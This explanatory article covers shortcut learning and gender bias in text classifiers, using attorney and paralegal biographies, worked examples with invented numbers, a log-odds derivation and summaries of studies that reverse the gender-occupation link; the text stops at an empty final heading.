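# Spurious correlations and subgroup bias in classifiers: what reversing the link between a protected attribute and a label reveals

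## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on a protected attribute?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories. Developers usually build one with machine learning. They collect examples, each with its correct answer (the label), and an algorithm adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. For example, a classifier might sort the subjects of short professional biographies into attorneys and paralegals, the assistants who do legal work under an attorney's supervision. Suppose that most attorneys in the training examples are men and most paralegals are women. Gender then predicts the label well, and a classifier can score highly by using words like "he" and "she" while making little use of the work that the biography describes. Such a classifier is more likely to misclassify female attorneys and male paralegals.

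In this example, gender is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the decision should not depend. The link between gender and occupation is a spurious correlation because it holds in the training data but is not part of the task and may change elsewhere. If a classifier uses such a link, the feature it relies on is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail in more demanding conditions. Its examples include image classifiers that recognised cows partly by the grass around them and failed when the cow stood on a beach.

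The link between gender and occupation is real in the labour market, so "spurious" is an awkward word for it. Statisticians use the word for a correlation that is not causal, but machine learning researchers mostly do not. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) classified 287 papers and found that 12 took a causal approach. More papers judged a correlation by whether it generalises to new data (126), whether it is relevant to the task (104) or whether using it does harm (80), and some used several of these criteria. A link with gender could easily meet the first criterion. Most nurses worldwide are women, and a classifier that used this fact might stay right on average for years. The objection has to rest on relevance and harm: being a woman is not part of what makes someone a nurse or a paralegal, and the classifier makes its errors on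 people who do not fit the pattern. More data would not settle this objection, because it is a judgement about the task.

### Why leaving out the gender column does not hide gender

A classifier can rely on gender even when gender is not given as a separate input. In a spreadsheet of applicants, withholding gender would mean dropping one column. A biography has no such column, but its pronouns and first names reveal gender. These are proxies, features from which a person or program can infer the protected attribute. Removing the obvious proxies leaves less obvious ones. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past human decisions. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could still infer gender from the names of all-women colleges.

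De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, measured how much gender information remains in online biographies after first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms" are deleted. They trained classifiers to predict each subject's gender from the remaining text. A classifier that used only a list of the words present was right 65.5% of the time, and a neural network was right 68.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The sample had equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, so the classifiers could not have inferred gender from occupation. Words such as "women", "husband" and "mother" were among the strongest predictors. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the deletion to the curtain in a blind orchestra audition, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal their gender.

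The remaining signal can be fainter than that. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) took 8,992 letters for candidates to an American anaesthesiology residency, replaced male terms with female ones throughout, and trained language models to predict the candidate's gender. The best model was 63% accurate, but 69% of the letters were for men, so always answering "man" would have been more accurate. Averaging the model's accuracy on women and on men corrects for this imbalance and gives 57%, against 50% for guessing. The words "delightful" and "humanitarian" were associated with women, and "military" and "combat" with men. A word that hints at gender can also be relevant to the decision, since a selection committee might well want to know about military service.

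### One table, three test sets

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 biographies, half of attorneys and half of paralegals, and 95% of them follow the link between gender and occupation. Each combination of label and attribute forms a group, so there are four. The table gives the size of each group in three possible test sets and the accuracy of two classifiers on each group.

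| Group | Linked set | Balanced set | Reversed set | Gender-only rule | Mixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male attorneys | 475 | 250 | 25 | 100% | 98% |
| Female attorneys | 25 | 250 | 475 | 0% | 40% |
| Male paralegals | 25 | 250 | 475 | 0% | 40% |
| Female paralegals | 475 | 250 | 25 | 100% | 98% |

The linked set keeps the association between gender and occupation found in training, the balanced set removes it, and the reversed set reverses it. Every set contains 500 attorneys, 500 paralegals, 500 men and 500 women, so the sets differ only in how gender and occupation are paired.

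The gender-only rule answers "attorney" for every man and "paralegal" for every woman. It gets 950 biographies right on the linked set, 500 on the balanced set and 50 on the reversed set. Few trained classifiers are that crude. The mixed classifier uses both gender and the description of the person's work, and it is right for 98% of the people who follow the link and 40% of those who do not. If $p$ is the share of biographies that follow the link, its overall accuracy is

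$$0.98\,p + 0.40\,(1-p),$$

which comes to 95.1% on linked data ($p = 0.95$), 69% on balanced data ($p = 0.5$) and 42.9% on reversed data ($p = 0.05$). The classifier is the same program throughout, and it treats each kind of person the same way throughout.

A change of this sort between training and use is a group shift, in which the groups become more or less common but the content of each stays the same. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) writes the data as a mixture $\sum_g q_g P_g$, where the shares $q_g$ can change but the distribution $P_g$ of examples within each group is fixed. Other things can change in practice. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats spurious correlation as one of four basic shifts, alongside rare labels, rare attributes and attributes that never appear in training. The examples within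 a group can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this on photographs of birds against land or water backgrounds by changing the mix of species in the rarest group. One training method had done slightly better than its rivals on the original photographs, but its performance on its hardest group fell by about 35% in this test. For the biographies, the equivalent would be a new set of female attorneys who practise different kinds of law from those in the training data.

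### Why an ordinary test misses it

Developers normally test a classifier on held-out data, a random portion of the collected examples that they keep out of training. Because the portion is random, it has the same 95% link between gender and label as the training data. Suppose a third classifier ignores gender and is right for 95% of the people in every group. On held-out data, this classifier and the gender-only rule both score 95%, while the mixed classifier scores 95.1%, so a developer who chose by that score would pick the mixed classifier. On the reversed set, the classifier that ignores gender would still score 95%, but the gender-only rule would score 5% and the mixed classifier 42.9%.

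Geirhos and colleagues make the same point with a toy problem. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, where each shape always appeared in the same corners of the image. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels to classify the training pictures and any test pictures from the same source. Its reliance on location became clear only when it was tested on new pictures with the shapes moved around. The problem has persisted despite better methods. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) still describe satisfying results on ordinary test data as masking such biases.

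### Measures that look past the average

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst, so it doesn't depend on the size of each group. It is 40% for the mixed classifier and zero for the gender-only rule, whichever test set is used. These numbers are invented but realistic. Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image model to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures. The model's average test accuracy was 94.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

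A practical weakness of the measure is that the worst group is often tiny. The linked set contains only 25 female attorneys, so one biography changes the classifier's accuracy on them by four points, and a result of 10 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 59%. A balanced set of the same total size has 250 female attorneys.

For decisions about people, the true positive rate gap is often easier to interpret. The true positive rate is the share of people with a given label whom the classifier labels correctly, and the gap is the difference in that share between two populations. De-Arteaga and colleagues compute it for each occupation as the rate for one gender minus the rate for the other. The mixed classifier finds 40% of female attorneys and 98% of male ones, a gap of 58 points. Among paralegals, it finds a smaller share of the men than of the women. They also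 point out that a gap that disadvantages an occupation's minority gender compounds the existing imbalance. Women are 5% of the attorneys in the linked set but only about 2% of the attorneys whom the mixed classifier correctly finds.

Both measures use the classifier's final decisions. Many classifiers first produce a score, such as the probability that a person is a paralegal, and someone then chooses a cut-off. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is calculated from the scores without a cut-off. It is the chance that a random positive example, here a paralegal, ranks above a random negative one, here an attorney. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that reversing the ranking would improve it. With ties counted as half, the gender-only rule has an AUROC of 0.95 on the linked set, 0.5 on the balanced set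 and 0.05 on the reversed set.

Real models show a milder version of the same decline. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) trained six language models on attorney and paralegal biographies with a 95% link between gender and occupation. In one of their two training set-ups, the average AUROC was 0.988 on linked data, 0.747 on balanced data and 0.271 on reversed data. Unlike worst-group accuracy, AUROC depends on the mix of groups in the test set. When 95% of paralegals are male and 95% of attorneys are female, about 90% of paralegal–attorney pairs match a male paralegal with a female attorney, the comparison in which gender misleads most. A model could therefore score 0.271 even if it has learned a good deal about legal work, because it gives gender more weight.

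### Balancing, reversing and editing

Balancing the test set means that gender no longer predicts the label. Because the four groups are the same size, overall accuracy is the unweighted average of their accuracies, which Yang and colleagues call adjusted accuracy. A classifier that uses only gender falls to 50%, and any accuracy the mixed classifier has above 50% comes from other information in the biographies.

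Reversing the link in the test set makes gender misleading, so accuracy drops further than it does on a balanced set. Under a pure group shift, though, reversed accuracy adds no information to the group accuracies. The mixed classifier's 95.1% and 42.9% average out at 69%, its balanced score, and all three figures can be calculated from the group accuracies of 98% and 40%. The reversed figure also depends on the share of biographies that go against the link. If that share is 75% instead of 95%, the same classifier scores 54.5%. The advantage of reversal is that its result is hard to explain away. A batch of difficult biographies might cause a drop from 95% to 69%, but difficulty alone should not push a two-way classifier well below guessing.

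Matton and colleagues used the same 582 biographies in all three tests so that no test would have harder biographies than another. Their linked set has 276 male and 15 female attorneys, and 15 male and 276 female paralegals. The reversed set swaps these numbers, and the balanced set splits each occupation almost evenly between men and women. Where they lacked enough real people for a group, they changed the gender in an existing biography without changing the description of the work.

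That kind of editing can also serve as a test. The tester changes the gender in one biography and compares the classifier's outputs for the two versions. This doesn't change the population or require the correct label. Matton and colleagues instructed a language model to change only pronouns, honorifics, first names and the names inside e-mail addresses, and had a second model check each rewrite. De-Arteaga and colleagues had earlier removed first names and swapped the other gender markers across their whole test set, which changed between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predicted occupations, depending on the type of classifier. They caution that such a swap shows what the classifier would predict if the biography used the other gender's words, not what it would predict if the person were of the other gender, since much else in the person's life and writing might differ too.

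If the biographies of male and female attorneys differed only in the edited words, the mixed classifier's 98% and 40% would require its verdict to flip for between 58% and 62% of attorneys. A much lower flip rate would mean that part of the gap comes from something the edit left in place. This could be a surviving proxy or a real difference in the work, since men and women may specialise in different things within an occupation. A classifier can also use gender without producing a gap in the group results. The neural network that De-Arteaga and colleagues trained gave weight to the word "women" even in occupations with little or no true positive rate gap.

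## Why does training produce this reliance, and why does reversal turn it into errors?

Standard training adjusts a classifier to minimise its average error over all the training examples together, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation. If gender carries information about the label that the rest of the text lacks, using gender lowers that average, so the classifier can learn to use it without being told to. Matton and colleagues derived how much weight gender gets in the best possible predictor, and their result explains both the high scores on data where gender and label are linked and the collapse on data where that link is reversed.

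### How much weight gender gets

Let $Y$ be the label, with $Y=1$ for paralegals and $Y=0$ for attorneys. Let $s$ be the subject's gender and $c$ the relevant content, meaning everything the biography reveals about the person's work. The central assumption is that content and gender are independent given the label. Among attorneys, men and women do the same kinds of work in the same proportions, and the same holds among paralegals. The probability of seeing a particular content and gender together then splits into two factors, $P(c \mid Y)\,P(s \mid Y)$, and Bayes' rule gives

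$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid c,s)}{P(Y=0 \mid c,s)} = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid c)}{P(Y=0 \mid c)} \times \frac{P(s \mid Y=1)}{P(s \mid Y=0)}.$$

The left side is the odds that the person is a paralegal, given the whole text. On the right, the odds from the content alone are multiplied by a factor that depends only on gender. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Writing $\text{logit}(p)$ for the log-odds $\log[p/(1-p)]$,

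$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1 \mid c,s) = \text{logit}\,P(Y=1 \mid c) + \lambda(s), \qquad \lambda(s) = \log\frac{P(s \mid Y=1)}{P(s \mid Y=0)}.$$

The best predictor for the training data therefore scores the biography's content, then adds one fixed amount for women and another for men, whatever work the biography describes.

Suppose 95% of paralegals are women and 95% of attorneys are men. For a woman, $\lambda$ is $\log(0.95/0.05) = \log 19$, or about 2.94. For a man it is −2.94. Suppose also that a biography's content alone gives the true label a probability of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. If the person's gender agrees with the label, the odds rise to 171 to 1 and the probability to 0.994. If it conflicts, the odds fall to 9 to 19 and the probability to 0.32, so the classifier gives the wrong answer. The table repeats this calculation for other links.

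| Share of each occupation that follows the link | $\lambda$ | Probability of the true label if gender agrees | If gender conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 75% | ±1.10 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 95% | ±2.94 | 0.994 | 0.32 |
| 99% | ±4.60 | 0.999 | 0.08 |

With a 95% link, the content has to support the true label at more than 0.95 before the classifier gets a female attorney right.

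Relying on gender is the correct strategy on the training data. If the content of every biography pointed to the right occupation with a probability of 0.90, a classifier that used only content would be right 90% of the time. The best predictor would follow gender whenever the two conflicted, because the odds of being right are 19 to 1 for gender and 9 to 1 for content, and it would be right 95% of the time. All its decisions would match those of the gender-only rule, so it would fail on reversed data in the same way. This reliance doesn't require a fault in the training algorithm, since an algorithm that minimised average error perfectly would arrive at the same classifier.

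Reversal makes the fixed adjustment wrong for almost everyone. When 95% of attorneys are women, being a woman is evidence for "attorney", and the right adjustment for a woman is −2.94. The classifier still adds 2.94. If a female attorney's content alone gives the right label a probability of 0.90, the adjusted probability should now be 0.994, but the classifier gives 0.32. It would have given her 0.32 before the reversal too, but this affected few attorneys because only one in twenty was a woman.

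The derivation also assumes that the classifier outputs the true probabilities for the training data, which real classifiers only approximate. Every combination of gender and occupation has to occur in training, since otherwise $\lambda$ is infinite, and only the link between gender and occupation may differ between training and test. The independence assumption is probably the least realistic. If female attorneys practise family law more often than male attorneys do, the words "family law" are evidence about both gender and occupation, and no single number describes what gender adds.

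Even so, the formula predicts that the same $\lambda$ should do more damage where the content is less informative. Matton and colleagues also trained their models to judge whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, with a user's opinion of the solution attached as the shortcut. This task was hard for the models, whose average AUROC after training without any link was 0.71, compared with 0.95 for the biographies. With a 75% link in training and its reverse in the test, AUROC fell to 0.38 for the maths problems but only to 0.88 for the biographies. In their other training set-up, the figures were 0.59 and 0.84.

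Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, found a similar pattern across ten pairs of occupations. They trained simple classifiers on biographies in which gender usually matched the occupation's typical gender, then reversed the link completely. They had also deliberately corrupted a quarter of the labels, which makes content less reliable. Average accuracy was 28.3% for the five most similar pairs and 58.4% for the five most different. Descriptions of similar jobs are harder to tell apart, so classifiers rely on gender in more cases. But the two sets of results overlap, and Grunenwald and colleagues caution that similarity does not fully explain the reliance.

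### Where the link comes from

The size of $\lambda$ depends on how strong the link is and does not indicate its origin. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three origins, using causal terms from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021). Both works mostly use reviews, news and films, so the demographic examples here are only illustrations.

The label can cause the feature. Suppose a company pays writers to invent biographies for training data and gives each writer an occupation. If the writers tend to choose "she" for nurses and "he" for surgeons, the occupation led to the pronoun. Different writers might produce a different link between occupation and pronoun.

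An attribute and a label can be correlated because they share a cause, which statisticians call confounding. The neighbourhood where people grow up can influence the dialect they write in and, if jobs there are scarce, whether they later fall behind on a loan. A lender's classifier that reads applicants' messages could then use dialect to predict default, though dialect does not cause it. The link between dialect and default would weaken if employers moved into the neighbourhood.

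How data are selected can create a link that does not exist in the wider population. If a firm has hired good men but only outstanding women, the women on its staff will outperform the men, even if male and female applicants are equally able. A classifier trained on staff records would learn that women perform better and would wrongly apply this to applicants.

Grunenwald and colleagues built each kind of link into three text datasets. They inserted marker words to imitate the first two origins and discarded selected examples to imitate the third. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained the standard way, first on ordinary held-out data and then with the link reversed.

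| Origin of the link | Helpfulness of book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label generates the feature | 81% → 12% | 81% → 42% | 81% → 15% |
| Common cause | 87% → 50% | 86% → 24% | 74% → 62% |
| Selection | 84% → 54% | 93% → 76% | 79% → 21% |

Guessing would score 25% on the news task, which has four categories, and 50% on the others. Accuracy fell in all nine cases, and no origin was consistently the worst. The rows don't allow a fair comparison between origins, because the strength of the link and the amount of label noise differed among them.

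The origin of the link matters more when deciding how a classifier without the reliance should behave. Veitch and colleagues call such a classifier counterfactually invariant, meaning that its prediction for a person would stay the same if the attribute, and whatever the attribute affects in the text, had been different. They prove that the observable consequences of this invariance depend on the causal setting. Where the label shapes the text, as an occupation shapes a biography, predictions must be independent of the attribute among people with the same label, which rules out a true positive rate gap. Where the text shapes the label, as when a committee reads an application and then decides, and a common cause produces the link, predictions must have the same overall distribution in both groups.

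Fairness researchers call these two conditions equalised odds and demographic parity, and a classifier generally cannot satisfy both. A developer who enforces the wrong one may discard useful information and leave the reliance in place. The right one is necessary for invariance but does not guarantee it.

### When the content alone would be enough

Models can learn shortcuts even when the content determines the label, which the log-odds formula does not explain. In that case, the log-odds from the content are already infinite, positive or negative, so adding $\lambda$ changes nothing. Yet although a photograph normally shows whether someone's hair is blond, the model that Sagawa and colleagues trained still misclassified most blond men.

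In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reproduced this in an artificial task. Each example had one feature that always matched the label, a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time, and 298 columns of random noise. The shortcut's values were ten times as large as those of the reliable feature. After training on 1,000 examples, a linear model classified all of them correctly. On new examples with the link between shortcut and label reversed, it was right less than 40% of the time.

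In their explanation, many different weightings of the features separate the two classes perfectly, but training with the usual loss function moves towards the one with the largest margin. This is the weighting with the smallest weights that still keep every example at least a set distance from the boundary. A shortcut with large values needs only a small weight, so training favours using it to classify the 90% of examples that follow the link. The model then in effect memorises the other 10% by fitting their random noise, which doesn't help it classify new people. On new examples, the model was right for about 90% of those that followed the link and about 30% of those that did not.

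In this setting, the training method contributes to the problem, because a better solution was available and training did not reach it. Puli and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples, so excess capacity is not required. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that linear networks trained with squared error, a different loss function, still rely on shortcuts when an added penalty controls the margin. The tendency towards large margins therefore does not fully explain the reliance on shortcuts.

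### Which cue wins when both fit the data

Puli and colleagues could make a shortcut attractive by multiplying it by ten, but what makes one cue stronger than another in ordinary text is much less obvious. In August 2026, researchers tried to measure this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. They chose 37 features that a passage can have or lack, such as being in Spanish, containing computer code or containing lies. They then trained classifiers on data in which two features always went together, so either feature could classify the training data perfectly. For example, one class contained Spanish passages with code and the other contained English prose. The test used Spanish prose and English passages with code, where the two features predict opposite classes.

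The 37 features gave 663 usable pairs. The researchers trained on each pair in both directions (Spanish code against English prose, then Spanish prose against English code), for a total of 1,326 contests. They trained classifiers in two ways, by fine-tuning, which adjusts the language model itself, and by probing, which leaves the model unchanged and draws a straight boundary through its representations, the vectors of numbers it produces for each passage.

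A single number per feature, which the researchers call feature strength, predicted most of the results. It works like a chess rating, in that the difference between two features' strengths predicts how far the classifier will lean towards the stronger one, measured in log-odds. When the researchers predicted each pair's result using strengths calculated from all the other pairs, they named the right winner in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. The rankings were also consistent. If one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first beat the third 98.4% of the time under fine-tuning.

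For probes, simple geometry explains most of this. Suppose one feature moves a passage's representation by a vector $a$ or by its opposite, and another moves it by $b$ or its opposite. The training classes then lie around $a+b$ and $-(a+b)$, and the probe scores passages along the direction $a+b$. A passage in which the features disagree lies at $a-b$, and its score is

$$(a+b)\cdot(a-b) = |a|^2 - |b|^2.$$

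The probe follows whichever feature moves the representation further. This explanation fits fine-tuned classifiers less well, and the researchers could not find out why. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made a fine-tuned classifier rely on it more, but barely affected a probe.

In some cases, the feature the model relied on depended on how the two features were paired in training. When the model was fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, it relied on mood, but when it was fine-tuned to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones, it relied on confidence. The same kind of switch occurred when the researchers paired sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) with hedging. A fixed strength for each feature cannot explain these switches. They were more common when the model's representations of the two features overlapped, but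 many overlapping pairs showed no switch. A model trained on mostly male attorneys and one trained on mostly female attorneys might therefore differ in how much they rely on gender.

The researchers put the chance that their overall story is right at about 80%, and think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. An AI system ran most of the experiments to human instructions, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers' main worry is the data, since one language model wrote most of the passages and another checked them. When two features had similar strengths, about 40% of the fine-tuned models learned neither and gave the same answer to almost everything. With six features instead of two, the probe and fine-tuning results agreed less closely.

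This evidence is also limited because none of the 37 features was gender, race or dialect. Some of the strongest features, such as the language of the passage, were present in every sentence. Pronouns also recur throughout a biography, so gender might well rank high, but that is a guess.

### Easy cues come early

Other researchers describe the same competition between cues in terms of predictivity and availability. A cue's predictivity is the share of examples in which it matches the label. Its availability is how easily a model can extract and use it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that availability is much harder to define mathematically. Pronouns are highly available because a model needs to recognise only a few common words, while the difference between an attorney's work and a paralegal's may depend on who drafted a document and who signed it.

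*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reported that when several features each predicted the label perfectly, networks relied only on the simplest. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that a feature's availability can outweigh how well it predicts the label. In one of its experiments, an image network favoured a shortcut that was less predictive than the intended feature but four times as available, with availability set by how many pixels each feature covered. The log-odds formula does not predict this result, because it weights cues only by the information they carry about the label.

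Training produces this reliance partly because networks can learn the shortcut before the relevant feature. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes networks that classify coloured digits by learning the colour at the very start of training, with the digit's shape becoming dominant only later. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves for a simplified model that the shortcut is learned faster at first if its signal is stronger than the relevant feature's after discounting for the examples in which the shortcut misleads.

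Learning the shortcut first can then hold back learning of the relevant feature. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a small network that learns to predict a label from three inputs. The label depends on whether the first two inputs are the same or different, a rule that is fairly hard to learn because neither input is useful alone. The third input usually matches the label. They prove that the network's weight on this third input grows exponentially fast. Once the network confidently classifies the examples where the third input matches the label, those examples produce very little further correction, and learning of the real rule stalls. Accuracy approaches 100% on these examples and 0% on the rest, even with enough data to learn the rule if the shortcut were absent.

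Their proof covers only links so strong that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. With a 95% link, that share stays constant. For that case they offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the rule too, without losing the shortcut, which would produce something like the mixed classifier.

If a model learns easy cues first, its early errors should fall mostly on the examples that break the link. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate that if a model follows the shortcut in 98% of cases and the link holds for 95% of examples, the exceptions are 5% of the data but about 72% of the errors. Their method repeatedly separates the examples a model gets right from those it gets wrong. It placed 82% of the land birds photographed over water, and 73% of the blond men, in its "hard"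 branches. This result is consistent with models learning easy cues first but doesn't establish it, because the log-odds formula also predicts that errors will concentrate in these groups.

### More data and larger models

More data can help a model move from an easy cue to a better one. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total length of a description that uses rule $p$ is

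$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to state the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples and $D(p)$ is the number of extra bits per example needed to make up for the rule's poor predictions. A shortcut is cheap to state but predicts less well. The content rule becomes the better choice when

$$N > \frac{L(\text{content}) - L(\text{shortcut})}{D(\text{shortcut}) - D(\text{content})}.$$

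In a hypothetical case where the content rule takes 3,000 more bits to state than the shortcut but saves 0.3 bits per example, the switch to the content rule comes at 10,000 examples. A stronger link improves the shortcut's predictions, so the content rule saves less per example and the switch comes later.

Marty and colleagues tested the formula on images of handwritten digits, with colour as the shortcut. Across different settings, the predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.976 with the points at which real networks changed their main cue. However, the networks changed gradually and used both cues around the switch.

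More data also had a drawback. Some images carried small watermarks that were highly predictive in the training data, but a network could use them only after memorising many different patterns. The networks relied on the shape of the digit when they had moderate amounts of data, and switched to the watermarks when they had more. The faint traces of gender in biographies and recommendation letters may be similarly complicated cues that a network learns only from a very large dataset, but nobody has tested this.

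*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that image models trained in the standard way did badly on their worst group at every size. When training gave extra weight to rare groups, larger models did worse on the worst group than smaller ones, perhaps because they could memorise more of the exceptions. The 2023 experiments on availability found that deeper networks relied more on shortcuts.

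Results for language models are more recent but less direct. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that, among models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones were no less affected by spurious correlations. However, it tested how well the models recalled facts and declined questions about unknown people, rather than how well they classified. In the feature-strength experiments, fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters produced a similar ranking of features (a rank correlation of 0.82). Size did help some weak features. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the harmfulness of advice competed noticeably better against superficial cues than it had in the small model, while lying and sycophancy gained less.

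## What happens when the link between gender and occupation is reversed?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from one dataset, Bias in Bios, which De-Arteaga and colleagues assembled from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. That occupation became the label, and a classifier had to predict it from the rest of the biography. The search produced 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The researchers inferred each person's gender, male or female, from the pronouns in the biography, and they acknowledge that this leaves out people who are neither.

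### Gender gaps follow the make-up of the occupation

De-Arteaga and colleagues first trained and tested classifiers on the web biographies without changing the link between gender and occupation. When an occupation had few members of one gender, the classifiers generally recognised a smaller share of them than of the other gender. Across the 28 occupations, the correlation between the percentage of women and the true positive rate gap (the women's rate minus the men's) was between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the type of classifier. Deleting first names and pronouns narrowed but did not close the gaps.

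The surgeons in the test data illustrate how such gaps compound an existing imbalance. Women are 14.6% of them. The simplest classifier, which uses only a list of the words present, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. If a recruiter used it to find surgeons, the ratio of women to men among the surgeons it correctly found would be

$$\frac{0.146}{0.854}\times\frac{0.545}{0.71} = 0.131,$$

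so women would make up 11.6% of them. The first factor is the existing imbalance and the second is the ratio of the two true positive rates. Whenever the rarer gender also has the lower rate, the second factor is below one and the imbalance grows.

Repeated use of the classifier would make the gender imbalance grow further. If the surgeons found in one round became the candidates for the next, and the classifier's detection rates for women and men did not change, women would be 9.2% of the surgeons after two rounds and 4.4% after five. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated ten such rounds in which the gap between the two rates widens as the minority gender becomes rarer, which speeds up the decline. Real hiring is less mechanical because recruiters also find people in other ways and new surgeons qualify every year.

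A different kind of feedback could occur when language models train on text that other models wrote. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model on real biographies, had it write new ones, and trained it on its own output for five rounds. After each round, they gave it real biographies and asked it to choose between the person's occupation and a related one, such as nurse and physician. When each synthetic biography began with the opening words of a real one, their summary measure of the true positive rate gaps rose from 13.2 to 20.4 by the fourth round and was 19.4 after the fifth. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the measure rose to 18.8 in the second round but fell back to 13.5 by the fifth, while accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. This kind of retraining can therefore widen the gaps, but not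 steadily.

Newer models have gaps too. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, identified the occupations of 69.2% of the men and 76.4% of the women in a reduced version of the dataset. The root-mean-square gap between men and women within occupations was much larger, at 28.5 points. Gaps in opposite directions partly cancel in the overall figures, but not in a root mean square. Some of the 28.5 points may be noise, because a reduced dataset has very few people in the rarer groups and chance differences increase this measure.

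These results fit the log-odds formula, which predicts errors on people whose gender is unusual for their occupation. But they don't establish that gender causes the errors, since men and women may do different work within the same occupation.

Removing the gender words and retesting on data where gender still predicts occupation gives only a weak indication of how much a model relies on gender. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) trained models on the biographies to tell surgeons from other physicians, after discarding nine in ten of the female surgeons and male physicians to encourage reliance on gender. Hiding the pronouns lowered accuracy only from 96.4% to 93.8%. Pronouns look like a minor cue on this test because almost everyone in it fits the link between gender and occupation.

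Reporting accuracy separately for men and women can still hide errors on smaller subgroups. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, trained a classifier on the same task that correctly classified 99.5% of the women and 94.0% of the men. But nearly all the women left after the discarding were physicians, so a classifier could misclassify many of the female surgeons and still score 99.5% on women as a whole.

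### Reversing the link for attorneys and paralegals

In a more direct test, Matton and colleagues fine-tuned each of six open language models, with between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters, on 1,000 attorney and 1,000 paralegal biographies. In the training data, 95% of the attorneys were male and 95% of the paralegals were female, so the models saw only about 50 female attorneys and 50 male paralegals. The researchers removed the words "attorney", "lawyer" and "paralegal" because they would have revealed the occupation. This also made the biographies less informative about occupation than many real ones, which tends to increase the influence of gender.

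They fine-tuned each model in two ways: whole-text training, in which the model learned to predict every word of the biography as well as the occupation, and answer-only training, in which it learned to predict only the occupation. For comparison, they also trained models on balanced data, in which gender and occupation were unrelated. The table gives the average AUROC of the six models on the same 582 test biographies, with the genders arranged in three ways.

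| Training | Linked test | Balanced test | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% link, whole text | 0.988 | 0.747 | 0.271 |
| 95% link, answer only | 0.992 | 0.793 | 0.378 |
| Balanced, whole text | 0.958 | 0.949 | 0.938 |
| Balanced, answer only | 0.956 | 0.950 | 0.945 |
| No fine-tuning | 0.814 | 0.789 | 0.762 |

Compared with balanced training, training with the link raises AUROC by 0.03 to 0.04 on linked data but lowers it on reversed data by 0.67 for whole-text training and 0.57 for answer-only training. On the reversed set, the models trained with the link had an accuracy of 29.2% (whole text) and 38.6% (answer only), compared with about 86% after balanced training. The reversed set still contains 30 people who follow the original link. If the models got all of those right, their accuracy for everyone else was about 25% (whole text) and 35% (answer only).

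The models were also confident in their wrong answers. Matton and colleagues measured the average gap between the models' predicted probabilities and how often those predictions were correct. For the models trained with the link, this gap was below 0.04 on linked data and above 0.50 on reversed data. Once the link had changed, a user could not rely on low confidence to flag the errors.

### What a score below guessing shows

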